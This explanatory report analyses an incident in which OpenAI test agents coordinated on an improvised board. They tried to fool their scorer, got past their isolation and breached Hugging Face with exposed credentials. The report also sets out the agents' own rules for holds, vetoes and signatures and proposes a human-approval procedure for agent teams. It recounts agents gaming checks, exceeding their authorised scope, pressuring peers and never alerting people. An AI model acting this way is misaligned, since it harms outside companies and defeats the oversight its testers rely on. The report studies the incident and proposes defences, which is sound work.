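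OpenAI reports that an internal team saw an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the service to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After heavy agent traffic made the service unavailable on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the board existed, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

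The new runs launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE10841, had a target whose specified flaw could not reveal the flag. It worked this out, noticed that other agents were using the same service, and posted a request for ideas late on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget found the board. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes, and the new agent became a planner. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents they sampled at random had received work that could be traced back to it.

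Over the following days, agents got past their isolation, reached the internet and tried to mislead the scorer. Some hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login details that were exposed online and shared them. Early on 11 July, the same agent extracted data from one of the company's servers. A second agent reproduced the result and posted its confirmation, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join. By the end, agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

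The second agent's post was a confirmed message because the agent had checked its content. The post showed that the method worked, which made joining more attractive, but nobody checked whether the agents were allowed to use the method.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues list as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an external process ended the runs, but don't know which one. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect the breach to its agents until 20 July, while investigating an alert about separate activity in its own systems.

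### How separate tasks produced one goal

Agents with different targets had little reason to swap solutions, but the same scorer graded them all. Unlike agents that could solve their tasks, those with impossible tasks needed to fool the scorer, and a method that worked for one of them would probably work for the others.

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These 198 supplied 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

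(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model has solved may still be possible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Even 30% would be about 269 tasks, which would mean that models produced correct answers for about 70 tasks that can't be solved as intended. Either the estimate is too high or some of those answers came from cheating.

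A simple calculation shows why agents with impossible tasks gained from working together. Suppose that 100 of them can each run one experiment, and that each experiment has a 1% chance of revealing a general way to mislead the scorer. An agent working alone succeeds with probability 0.01. If the agents share their results, all of them succeed with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The agents came to share a goal because it was a useful step towards many separate goals. Unlike a proper common objective, it had no scope or stopping condition.

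The goal was also based on a mistake. Within hours, the agents had a way to obtain flags without solving their tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Much of their later work, including most of their interest in Hugging Face, came from trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, before it could learn much about the scoring.

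### Why agents joined the attack

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined, though some only briefly.

The 1,200 agents on the board were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and they mostly got there by looking for ways around their tasks, so this figure doesn't mean that nine out of ten test agents would attack a company. Anderson similarly says that the agents' reasoning shows bad behaviour spreading from one to another, but that those that found the board may have been easier to persuade because they were already trying to cheat.

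Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
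| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

For about 60% of these agents, the main reason was the scorer, and for about 30% it was solutions or records. But OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because a record of an earlier run could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer.

Only a quarter of the agents cited an assignment or a division of labour, so most did not need orders to join. They also understood the scope. One agent noted that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

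### Runs risked for the group

Agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. Wijk and colleagues looked for free-riding but didn't notice any. In a conference talk reported by SC Media (2026), Eric Wallace, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that agents with different tasks reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time.

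Some agents even ran experiments that could end their own runs. One volunteered to test whether it could trigger a restart of its environment, and never reported back. Within ten minutes, others concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone against repeating the test. In other experiments, an agent set up a program to send information about the scorer to the board after the agent had submitted its answer. The agent would no longer be running by then, so only others could benefit.

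Many volunteers had little to lose because their budgets were nearly used up, or because they had already seen a flag obtained by the wrong route and believed the scorer would disqualify them. Recruiters sought out these agents and pressured them. One agent agreed to an experiment and later tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent reminded it that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds, and asked it to "please honor commit". The reluctant agent then decided to go ahead, though the investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

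Agents could be less willing to help others when they had more to lose. The agent that first proposed sending information after submission prepared an ambitious program to do so itself, estimated the risk to its own task, and removed the program minutes before it finished. The agents' altruism had real effects, but it required the least sacrifice from agents that had already given up on their own scores.

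### Rare refusals and no reports

Few agents refused to take part. One saw evidence of the attack, called it malicious and decided to avoid it. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but went on using stolen login details. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Agents raised ethical concerns in other cases too, but these rarely changed what they did.

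None of the agents told a person. Wijk and colleagues searched their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting someone and found between three and six. Some of these agents thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. One asked itself whether it could notify anybody and answered "No user." Some treated the board as the authority to report to, although most of its members were taking part in the attack.

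### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that seldom gave up and messages from peers. The models were more likely to use the board when they had harder tasks or larger reasoning budgets. Some had budgets far larger than OpenAI offers its customers.

Earlier training had made this more likely. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through a permitted collaboration tool. OpenAI searched past training runs and found rare cases in which agents had improvised a channel even though the tool was switched off, and training had then rewarded the result. In one run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

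Training had also rewarded cheating. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received full credit. OpenAI says that over the training runs behind the incident, agents cheated like this more often, and more often tried to probe the surrounding infrastructure when the expected tools didn't work.

The combination may not be rare. The attack on Hugging Face was exceptional, but several of the conditions behind it have also occurred in other cases. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Anderson cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

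### What OpenAI plans to change

The first changes concern isolation. High-risk agents will run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is also restricting or replacing the services agents share, such as the one that hosted the board. This addresses a basic flaw in the July test, where the agents had separate machines but could all write to the same place.

OpenAI is also extending its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning, aiming to cover every workload that uses tools. It says its present monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. However, an alert in June had already led staff to the board, and they let the run continue. A new rule may therefore matter more than the monitor. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless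 they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

In training, OpenAI will penalise misaligned behaviour more widely, teach models to be more honest about failures, and make them harder to influence through unverified channels. It will also set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. For incident response, it will define who can stop a test and which signs of misbehaviour require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

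OpenAI also reports an encouraging preliminary result. When it gave models the instructions and software that customers' versions run with, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. Large teams need an even bigger reduction, though. Suppose that 20,000 agents each have a 1% chance of finding a way out. About 200 will find one. If the chance falls to 0.01%, the expected number is two, and the probability that at least one agent succeeds is still

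1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

One success may be enough if that agent can tell the others. The shared channel has to be closed as well.

The plan doesn't include a programme to find and remove impossible tasks. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that the scale of training makes it hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended.

### What the outside investigators could check

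Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They started with a selection of transcripts that turned out to cover only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. After they told OpenAI about the gap, they received a much fuller set. To test its completeness, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the set for their senders. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely sender for six more, so they believe they saw a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

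This makes the existence and rough size of the collaboration well established. The finer figures are less certain because most of the analysis was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The investigators found it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from this automated analysis. The investigators didn't inspect the 100 classified motives in detail, and they based the finding that agents knew they were out of bounds on only 10 to 30 transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small passages that agents had falsified as experiments.

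OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published investigation, and it allowed at most 30 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators influenced some of their decisions about the text.

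The investigators' remit excluded events before 26 June and after 13 July, the origins of the behaviour in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the planned remedies. OpenAI's explanation that behaviour learned in permitted multi-agent training carried over to forbidden channels therefore rests on OpenAI's own analysis. The investigators also couldn't run the internal model, so they couldn't test how it would have behaved without a board or with a solvable task.

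### Would a different test have prevented it?

A permitted channel would probably not have prevented the attack on its own. Agents with impossible tasks would still have had a reason to mislead the scorer, and could have organised sooner. OpenAI's account of training suggests that experience with a permitted channel encouraged the agents to improvise others. The main benefit would have been letting testers read the messages and stop the run, but staff who learned of the board in June didn't do so. A channel would also have changed what ExploitGym measured, since OpenAI wanted to know what each agent could do alone. Blocking communication properly makes more sense for that purpose. A permitted channel suits tests in which agents are supposed to work as a team.

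The evidence for giving agents only solvable tasks is much stronger. PHASEONE10841 started the board because its task was impossible, and 93% of the tasks under discussion were among the 198 (22% of the total) that no model had solved. Removing those 198 tasks would probably have made the board much smaller. Agents might still have used it, because those with hard but solvable tasks also run for a long time and get stuck. The 93% figure doesn't separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of extra time.

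This remedy also works only for benchmarks. A tester can remove a broken task from ExploitGym, but nobody knows in advance whether a real web shop has a weakness on its login page. If it has none, an agent that must find one faces an impossible task. The common objective for the web shop therefore allows agents to stop without a finding.

Neither report tests whether a reward for giving up would have worked. There is fairly good indirect evidence that it would have, because many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible. PHASEONE10841, for example, could explain exactly why the specified flaw was useless. That explanation would have been valuable to the people running the test, but the scorer had no way to accept it, so the agent asked its peers for help instead.

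Such a reward would have to be part of training, since a model's habits are already formed when a test begins. Agents may still give up too soon even if giving up earns a smaller reward than a solution. If declaring a task impossible always earns 0.4 and solving it earns 1, an agent with a 30% chance of success gets a higher average reward by giving up. Trainers could reduce this problem by adding tasks whose status they know, rewarding "impossible" on those they deliberately made unsolvable and penalising it on those with a known solution.

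A direct experiment would give agents the same set of tasks, some of them impossible, in a network with no route to outside systems. Only half the agents could earn credit by submitting a documented claim that a task was impossible. The testers would count how many agents in each group tried to leave the scope or contact other agents. The experiment would have to use a different model, because OpenAI has deactivated the one behind most of the attack.

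## The Hugging Face incident: the agents' own rules for holds, vetoes and signatures

The message board that OpenAI's test agents used in July 2026 was a list of entries in a service meant for software packages. It had no accounts, threads or moderators, and any agent could post under any name. Over about four days, the agents made up conventions to fill these gaps, and Wijk and colleagues traced how those conventions developed. The agents used the conventions to cheat and to attack Hugging Face, but an authorised team would face many of the same problems.

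### Names, message types and replies

An agent reading the board had to work out who had posted an entry and whether it needed an answer. On the first evening, agents began to label their entries with a name, usually taken from their task, and a word for the type of message, such as ASK, ANSWER, RESULT or URGENT. They also began every message with "zz", probably to put it at the top, because the tool they used to read the list of entries sorted it in reverse alphabetical order.

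Agents usually ended a question with a label for the answer, so that they could search for that label instead of reading the whole board. Replies also cleared up misunderstandings. When one agent asked another for a method it believed the other had, the second agent replied that it had something different and offered to review the first agent's work instead.

New agents learned these conventions by reading the board. They often understood terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A team of different models might need written instructions.

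Names identified the agents fairly well, even without any security. The investigators could trace nearly every message to the agent that wrote it, and found that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout. The agents later began using signatures because of the exceptions.

### Mailboxes

By the evening of 9 July, an agent had to load 14 megabytes to list the board's top level. One agent therefore created a separate directory where others could leave it messages. It announced this mailbox on the board, but no agent ever used it.

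About five hours later, an agent called 23619E had the same problem and seems to have independently reinvented the mailbox. It posted instructions for using its mailbox. A few minutes later it wanted to write to a colleague with the same task, found that the colleague had no mailbox, and went back to the main list. The colleague first used 23619E's mailbox about five hours later and had set up its own by 11 July.

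The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after 23619E's invention, when an agent looked at another new mailbox, decided to follow the convention and created one that eventually held 124 entries. Mailboxes spread slowly at first because they were of little use until other agents adopted them. Agents could still post to the main list in the meantime, which helped.

### What the message counts show

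Wijk and colleagues sorted the board's entries by type. These are the figures for 7 to 13 July:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims and holds | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Files | 5,161 |

Excluding files, there were 70,288 messages, about 5% of which were for coordination. Agents had to split files into pieces, so the 5,161 files took up 972,978 entries. Another 75,169 entries fit none of the types, and most are probably pieces of files too.

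These counts come from text patterns written largely by AI agents, and the investigators checked samples rather than every pattern. The coordination patterns match only the beginning of a message, so a reply that opens with thanks and ends with "I hold" counts as information. A plan counts as coordination even if it asks nobody to wait. The figure of 3,810 is a rough measure of coordination, not a count of holds and vetoes.

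Another set of labels covers how agents addressed their messages, and a message can have more than one of these labels. The set includes 19,504 messages in mailboxes and 24,778 addressed to a particular agent. Wijk and colleagues suspect the second figure is much too low, because they used a strict rule to avoid false matches.

### Owners, holds and vetoes

The agent that became the main planner noticed "too many duplicate efforts" on the board. Agents also interfered with one another when they changed the same shared file or service. They began to use five terms to prevent this. Judging from the messages that Wijk and colleagues quote, the terms meant roughly the following:

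- *Owner*: the agent responsible for a job or a shared object, and sometimes the only one allowed to change it.
- *HOLD*: wait, or leave something as it is for now.
- *GO*: approval to carry out a step.
- *VETO*: an objection meant to block a proposed step.
- *STOP*: an instruction to end something.

No software enforced any of these, so they worked only if agents read the messages and chose to comply.

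Under one team's "single writer" rule, only the owner of a stored file was supposed to write to its location. One file disappeared, and its owner didn't respond. A teammate tested its own copy but was reluctant to break the rule. "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" it asked itself. It recalled that another agent had waited for a time in a similar emergency and then acted. The teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and put its copy in place. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate for taking over and said it would hold its own changes.

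The teammate handled the takeover carefully, but the takeover still depended on the owner giving way. If the owner had resumed its work without reading the board, the two could have overwritten each other's files. Software that rejects commands from a former owner would have prevented this. With regular automatic status messages, the teammate could have checked whether the owner was still running. Agents did set up such messages, but they did so to study when their environments reset. The countdown also couldn't make the job legitimate, because the file was a modified copy of a test target and the team hoped to replace the real target with it.

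Another agent made a higher-stakes proposal and announced that it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. Nobody answered, so it went ahead.

A short calculation shows how little this silence meant. Suppose that each of ten colleagues looks at the board once every ten minutes, at a random moment. A given colleague looks within the 40 seconds with probability 40/600, or about 7%. The probability that at least one of the ten looks is

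1 − (14/15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

If only one colleague knows why the proposal is dangerous, the chance of a useful veto is at most 7%. The actual chance is lower because that colleague also needs time to think and reply. A longer window would have helped, but the agent would still have treated silence as consent.

A third agent issued a HOLD on shared files that a scheduled job was going to use. Someone changed the files anyway, so the job would have used the wrong version. The agent concluded that a colleague was reckless or malicious, and decided to change the files back at once and post a VETO. But the colleague may not have seen the HOLD, and if it believed its own version was right, the two could have kept undoing each other's changes. A lock on the files would have prevented the change, and the colleague would have learned why. In another case, an agent kept to a hold even though it noticed many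 others violating it, so the most cooperative agent waited while the others went ahead.

The veto on emailing a dataset's owner did work, because the agent planning the email had asked a colleague for "CONSENT or VETO" and waited for the answer. Asking for an explicit answer is much safer than announcing a countdown. However, both agents belonged to a group that was already breaking the rules, so even consent would not have authorised the email.

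Holds and vetoes may have made some agents less cautious. One agent had obtained login details for an outside computing service. It noted that there were no holds and that the board didn't prohibit using the details, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. In an authorised team, the scope should list what agents may do, so that the absence of an objection never counts as permission.

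### How a digital signature works

A digital signature allows a recipient to check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. It takes three steps:

1. The sender's software creates a *key pair*, which consists of a private key and a matching public key. The sender keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. To sign a message, the software calculates a signature from the message and the private key, and attaches it.
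3. The receiver's software checks the message and its signature against the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the message or signed it with a different private key.

The older RSA method can illustrate this with small numbers. Let the public key be the pair 3 and 33, and the private key 7. To sign the message "2", the sender raises 2 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

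2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 29

The signature is 29. The receiver raises it to the power of 3 and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

29³ = 24,389, which leaves a remainder of 2

This matches the message. If somebody had changed the message to "3", the check would still give 2, and the mismatch would reveal the forgery. Anyone could work out the private key from the public one with numbers this small, but real keys are far too large for that. Real systems also sign a short code computed from the whole message. The agents on the board used a newer method called Ed25519, which has the same three steps but uses different arithmetic.

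### Impersonation and the move to signatures

Around 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action. A different agent warned that somebody could do this on purpose, since "names can be posted by anyone".

An agent called CDA23, one of the main coordinators that day, then announced that future GO messages would need a signature. It published its public key at 07:33. Wijk and colleagues found public keys for at least 19 agents that day, all of which had appeared by 09:51. Signatures probably spread faster than mailboxes because a coordinator required them, while mailboxes were optional.

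The agents sent 429 signed messages that day, 90 of them from CDA23. A commentary on the investigation, *the agents used better integrity primitives*, points out that this is a small part of the roughly 63,000 messages with readable content. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of those messages came before the agents had signatures. Some agents also reserved signatures for important messages, including one that created its key pair only for high-stakes approvals and acknowledgements. These messages matter most, so a low overall share doesn't mean the scheme failed.

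Signing failed when agents skipped the check. Several agents verified CDA23's first signed message, and one of them also verified the next two. But another agent considered verifying a signature, noted that the message seemed to come from an agent called FreshX, and ran the script it had received. It then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. An unchecked signature is worse than none because it makes a forged message look more trustworthy. The receiving software should therefore check every signature before an agent reads the message, and reject any message that fails.

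### What a valid signature leaves open

If two messages pass the check with the same public key, the same key holder signed both and nobody has altered them since. The check confirms the sender only as "whoever holds this key".

The signature check doesn't show who first claimed a name. Agents on the board accepted the first key they saw under a name, which is called *trust on first use*. If an impostor had published a key as CDA23 at 07:30, its messages would have passed the check and the real CDA23's would have failed. An agent could also publish several keys under different names and vote once with each. In an authorised team, the testers can prevent both by registering one key per agent before the test starts.

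A valid signature also doesn't show that a statement is true, only who made it. On 11 July, before signatures came into use, an agent predicted a wave of resets based on the time between the last two waves. It persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the wave didn't come when predicted, and signing the prediction wouldn't have made it more accurate.

A signature also doesn't show that an action is allowed. CDA23's signed GO could prove that CDA23 had approved a step, but CDA23 had no right to approve attacks on anyone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of this problem, in which an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it to act on its behalf. The paper recommends that software check current permissions at every sensitive action and never accept another agent's request as proof of authorisation.

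### Replay

In a *replay*, someone resends a genuine signed message. For example, on Tuesday an agent might reuse Monday's approval of a database reset. The signature is still valid, so the agent doesn't need the private key.

The format that CDA23 introduced consisted of the text and a signature. Many agents wrote a time in their messages, but the format didn't require it. Three additional fields would limit replay, provided the signature covers them:

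- A *run identifier* states which test the message belongs to. The receiver rejects Monday's approval during Tuesday's run.
- A *sequence number* increases with every message from a sender. If the receiver has accepted number 12, it rejects a second copy of 12 and anything lower.
- An *expiry time* states when the message stops being valid. This catches an approval that somebody held back and delivered hours later, which would pass the other two checks if the sender had sent nothing since.

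The receiver must remember the last number it accepted. If a reset erases this memory, old messages look new, so the number should be stored outside the agent's environment. Checking the expiry time requires a reliable clock, preferably the one on the testers' server. Even with all three fields, an agent can misuse a valid approval before it expires unless the approval also names the exact action and target.

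### A proposed procedure for an authorised team

The following procedure is an untested proposal based on the incident. It assumes a team whose members are allowed to communicate and a server that the testers control.

Every request uses a form. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed formats like this for agents that pass work to each other. In their invented example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight without naming the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong city. If the request had included a required field for the departure airport, the booking agent would have stopped and asked when it found the field empty.

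For the web shop, suppose that agent D wants to follow the link on the stock page to the supplier's ordering system. Its form could look like this:

| Field | Agent D's entry |
|---|---|
| Run and sequence number | Run 7, message 41 |
| Sender | Agent D |
| Decision-maker | The test leader on duty, by name |
| Exact action and target | Open the supplier's login page once |
| Reason | The shop may give visitors access to supplier data |
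| Evidence | The server's own copy of the stock page with the link |
| Possible harm | Unauthorised access to another company's system |
| Deadline | 14:30, then the request lapses |

The evidence should come from a log that agents can't edit. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name. Four agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days. A field showing who had created the file, and from what source, could have exposed the mistake.

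The procedure then has six rules:

1. The agent writes the content, and the testers' software adds the run, number and sender and signs the form. *The agents used better integrity primitives* makes a similar suggestion for records of agents' actions, which software outside the agent's control should sign. An agent that never holds a private key can't lend it or lose it.
2. The server checks the signature, number, expiry time and required fields. It returns a receipt, which confirms only that a complete request arrived.
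3. The server passes the request to the named decision-maker. Other agents can add evidence or objections, but they can't approve anything on that person's behalf. For risky steps inside the scope, the decision-maker can be an arbiter or a quorum. For anything outside it, only the people running the test can decide.
4. If the deadline passes without an answer, nothing happens. The agent continues with other work.
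5. An approval covers one action on one target for a limited time. The software that runs commands checks it again immediately before the action, in case somebody has withdrawn it.
6. The people running the test can stop the whole team at any time. The software then blocks all commands, cancels open approvals and shuts down every agent. No vote can lift the stop.

The stop has to work even if an agent never reads the message, and it has to reach any helpers that agents have started. Reid and colleagues warn that such helpers can keep running unnoticed after the agent in charge has ended. They recommend passing the shutdown on to the helpers and giving each one a fixed maximum lifespan.

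### A request to leave the scope

At 14:00, agent D submits its form. The server confirms receipt within seconds. It compares the target with the list of permitted systems, finds that the supplier isn't on it, and sends the request to the test leader. A network rule still blocks the supplier's address.

Agent D returns to the stock page. Agent A comments that the supplier's system probably belongs to the same company, and agent B adds that it would open the link too. The server attaches both comments to the request. They don't count as votes, but A's comment could be useful if A can show where its information comes from.

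At 14:15, agent C misreads a note about another request and posts on the shared record that the test leader has agreed. If agent D then tries to open the link, the command software looks for an approval of message 41, finds none and blocks the command, even though C's message has a genuine signature.

At 14:20, the test leader refuses the request because the supplier hasn't consented to a test. The server signs and stores the refusal with its reason, and sends it to all four agents. Agent D may ask again only if it has new evidence, such as written permission from the supplier that the test leader can verify. If the test leader had been away, the request would have expired at 14:30 and the link would have stayed closed.

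The link on the stock page is in scope, so agent D still reports that the shop shows it to visitors and that nobody has tested where it leads. The owner can then ask the supplier for permission to run a separate test.

### What the delay costs

The procedure would be far too slow if it applied to every step. Suppose 45 agents each take 40 steps an hour, or 1,800 in total, and a person needs one minute to judge each request. One reviewer can handle 60 requests an hour, so the team would run at a thirtieth of its speed. If only 1% of steps need approval, the reviewer receives 18 requests an hour and spends 18 minutes on them.

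As with quorums, agents should therefore need approval only for steps that can't be undone, might harm others' work or might fall outside the scope. They should otherwise explore freely. Reid and colleagues similarly propose leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and reserving human review for serious or unusual ones.

The reviewer can still get more requests than they can handle. If the agents in this example sought approval for 5% of their steps, the reviewer would receive 90 requests an hour and fall further and further behind. Tired reviewers also tend to approve requests without reading them properly, and in this procedure a careless approval might do damage, though an unanswered request does not. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and slowing the agents down or adding reviewers when requests exceed it. They also suggest slipping in requests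 that should be refused, to test whether the reviewer notices.

The team will miss some findings by waiting. A login session may expire after ten minutes, and a real attacker wouldn't ask before using it. If the session is clearly inside the scope and using it is harmless, agent D shouldn't have to ask either. If it leads to the supplier's system, the team has to accept missing the finding.

The procedure also doesn't work if an agent avoids it. The agents on OpenAI's board weren't supposed to communicate at all, so a request form wouldn't have constrained them. An agent might also describe a step outside the scope as ordinary work inside it. So the network rule has to apply regardless of what an agent writes on the form, and the testers should compare the two logs. A blocked connection without a matching request means an agent tried to leave the scope without asking.
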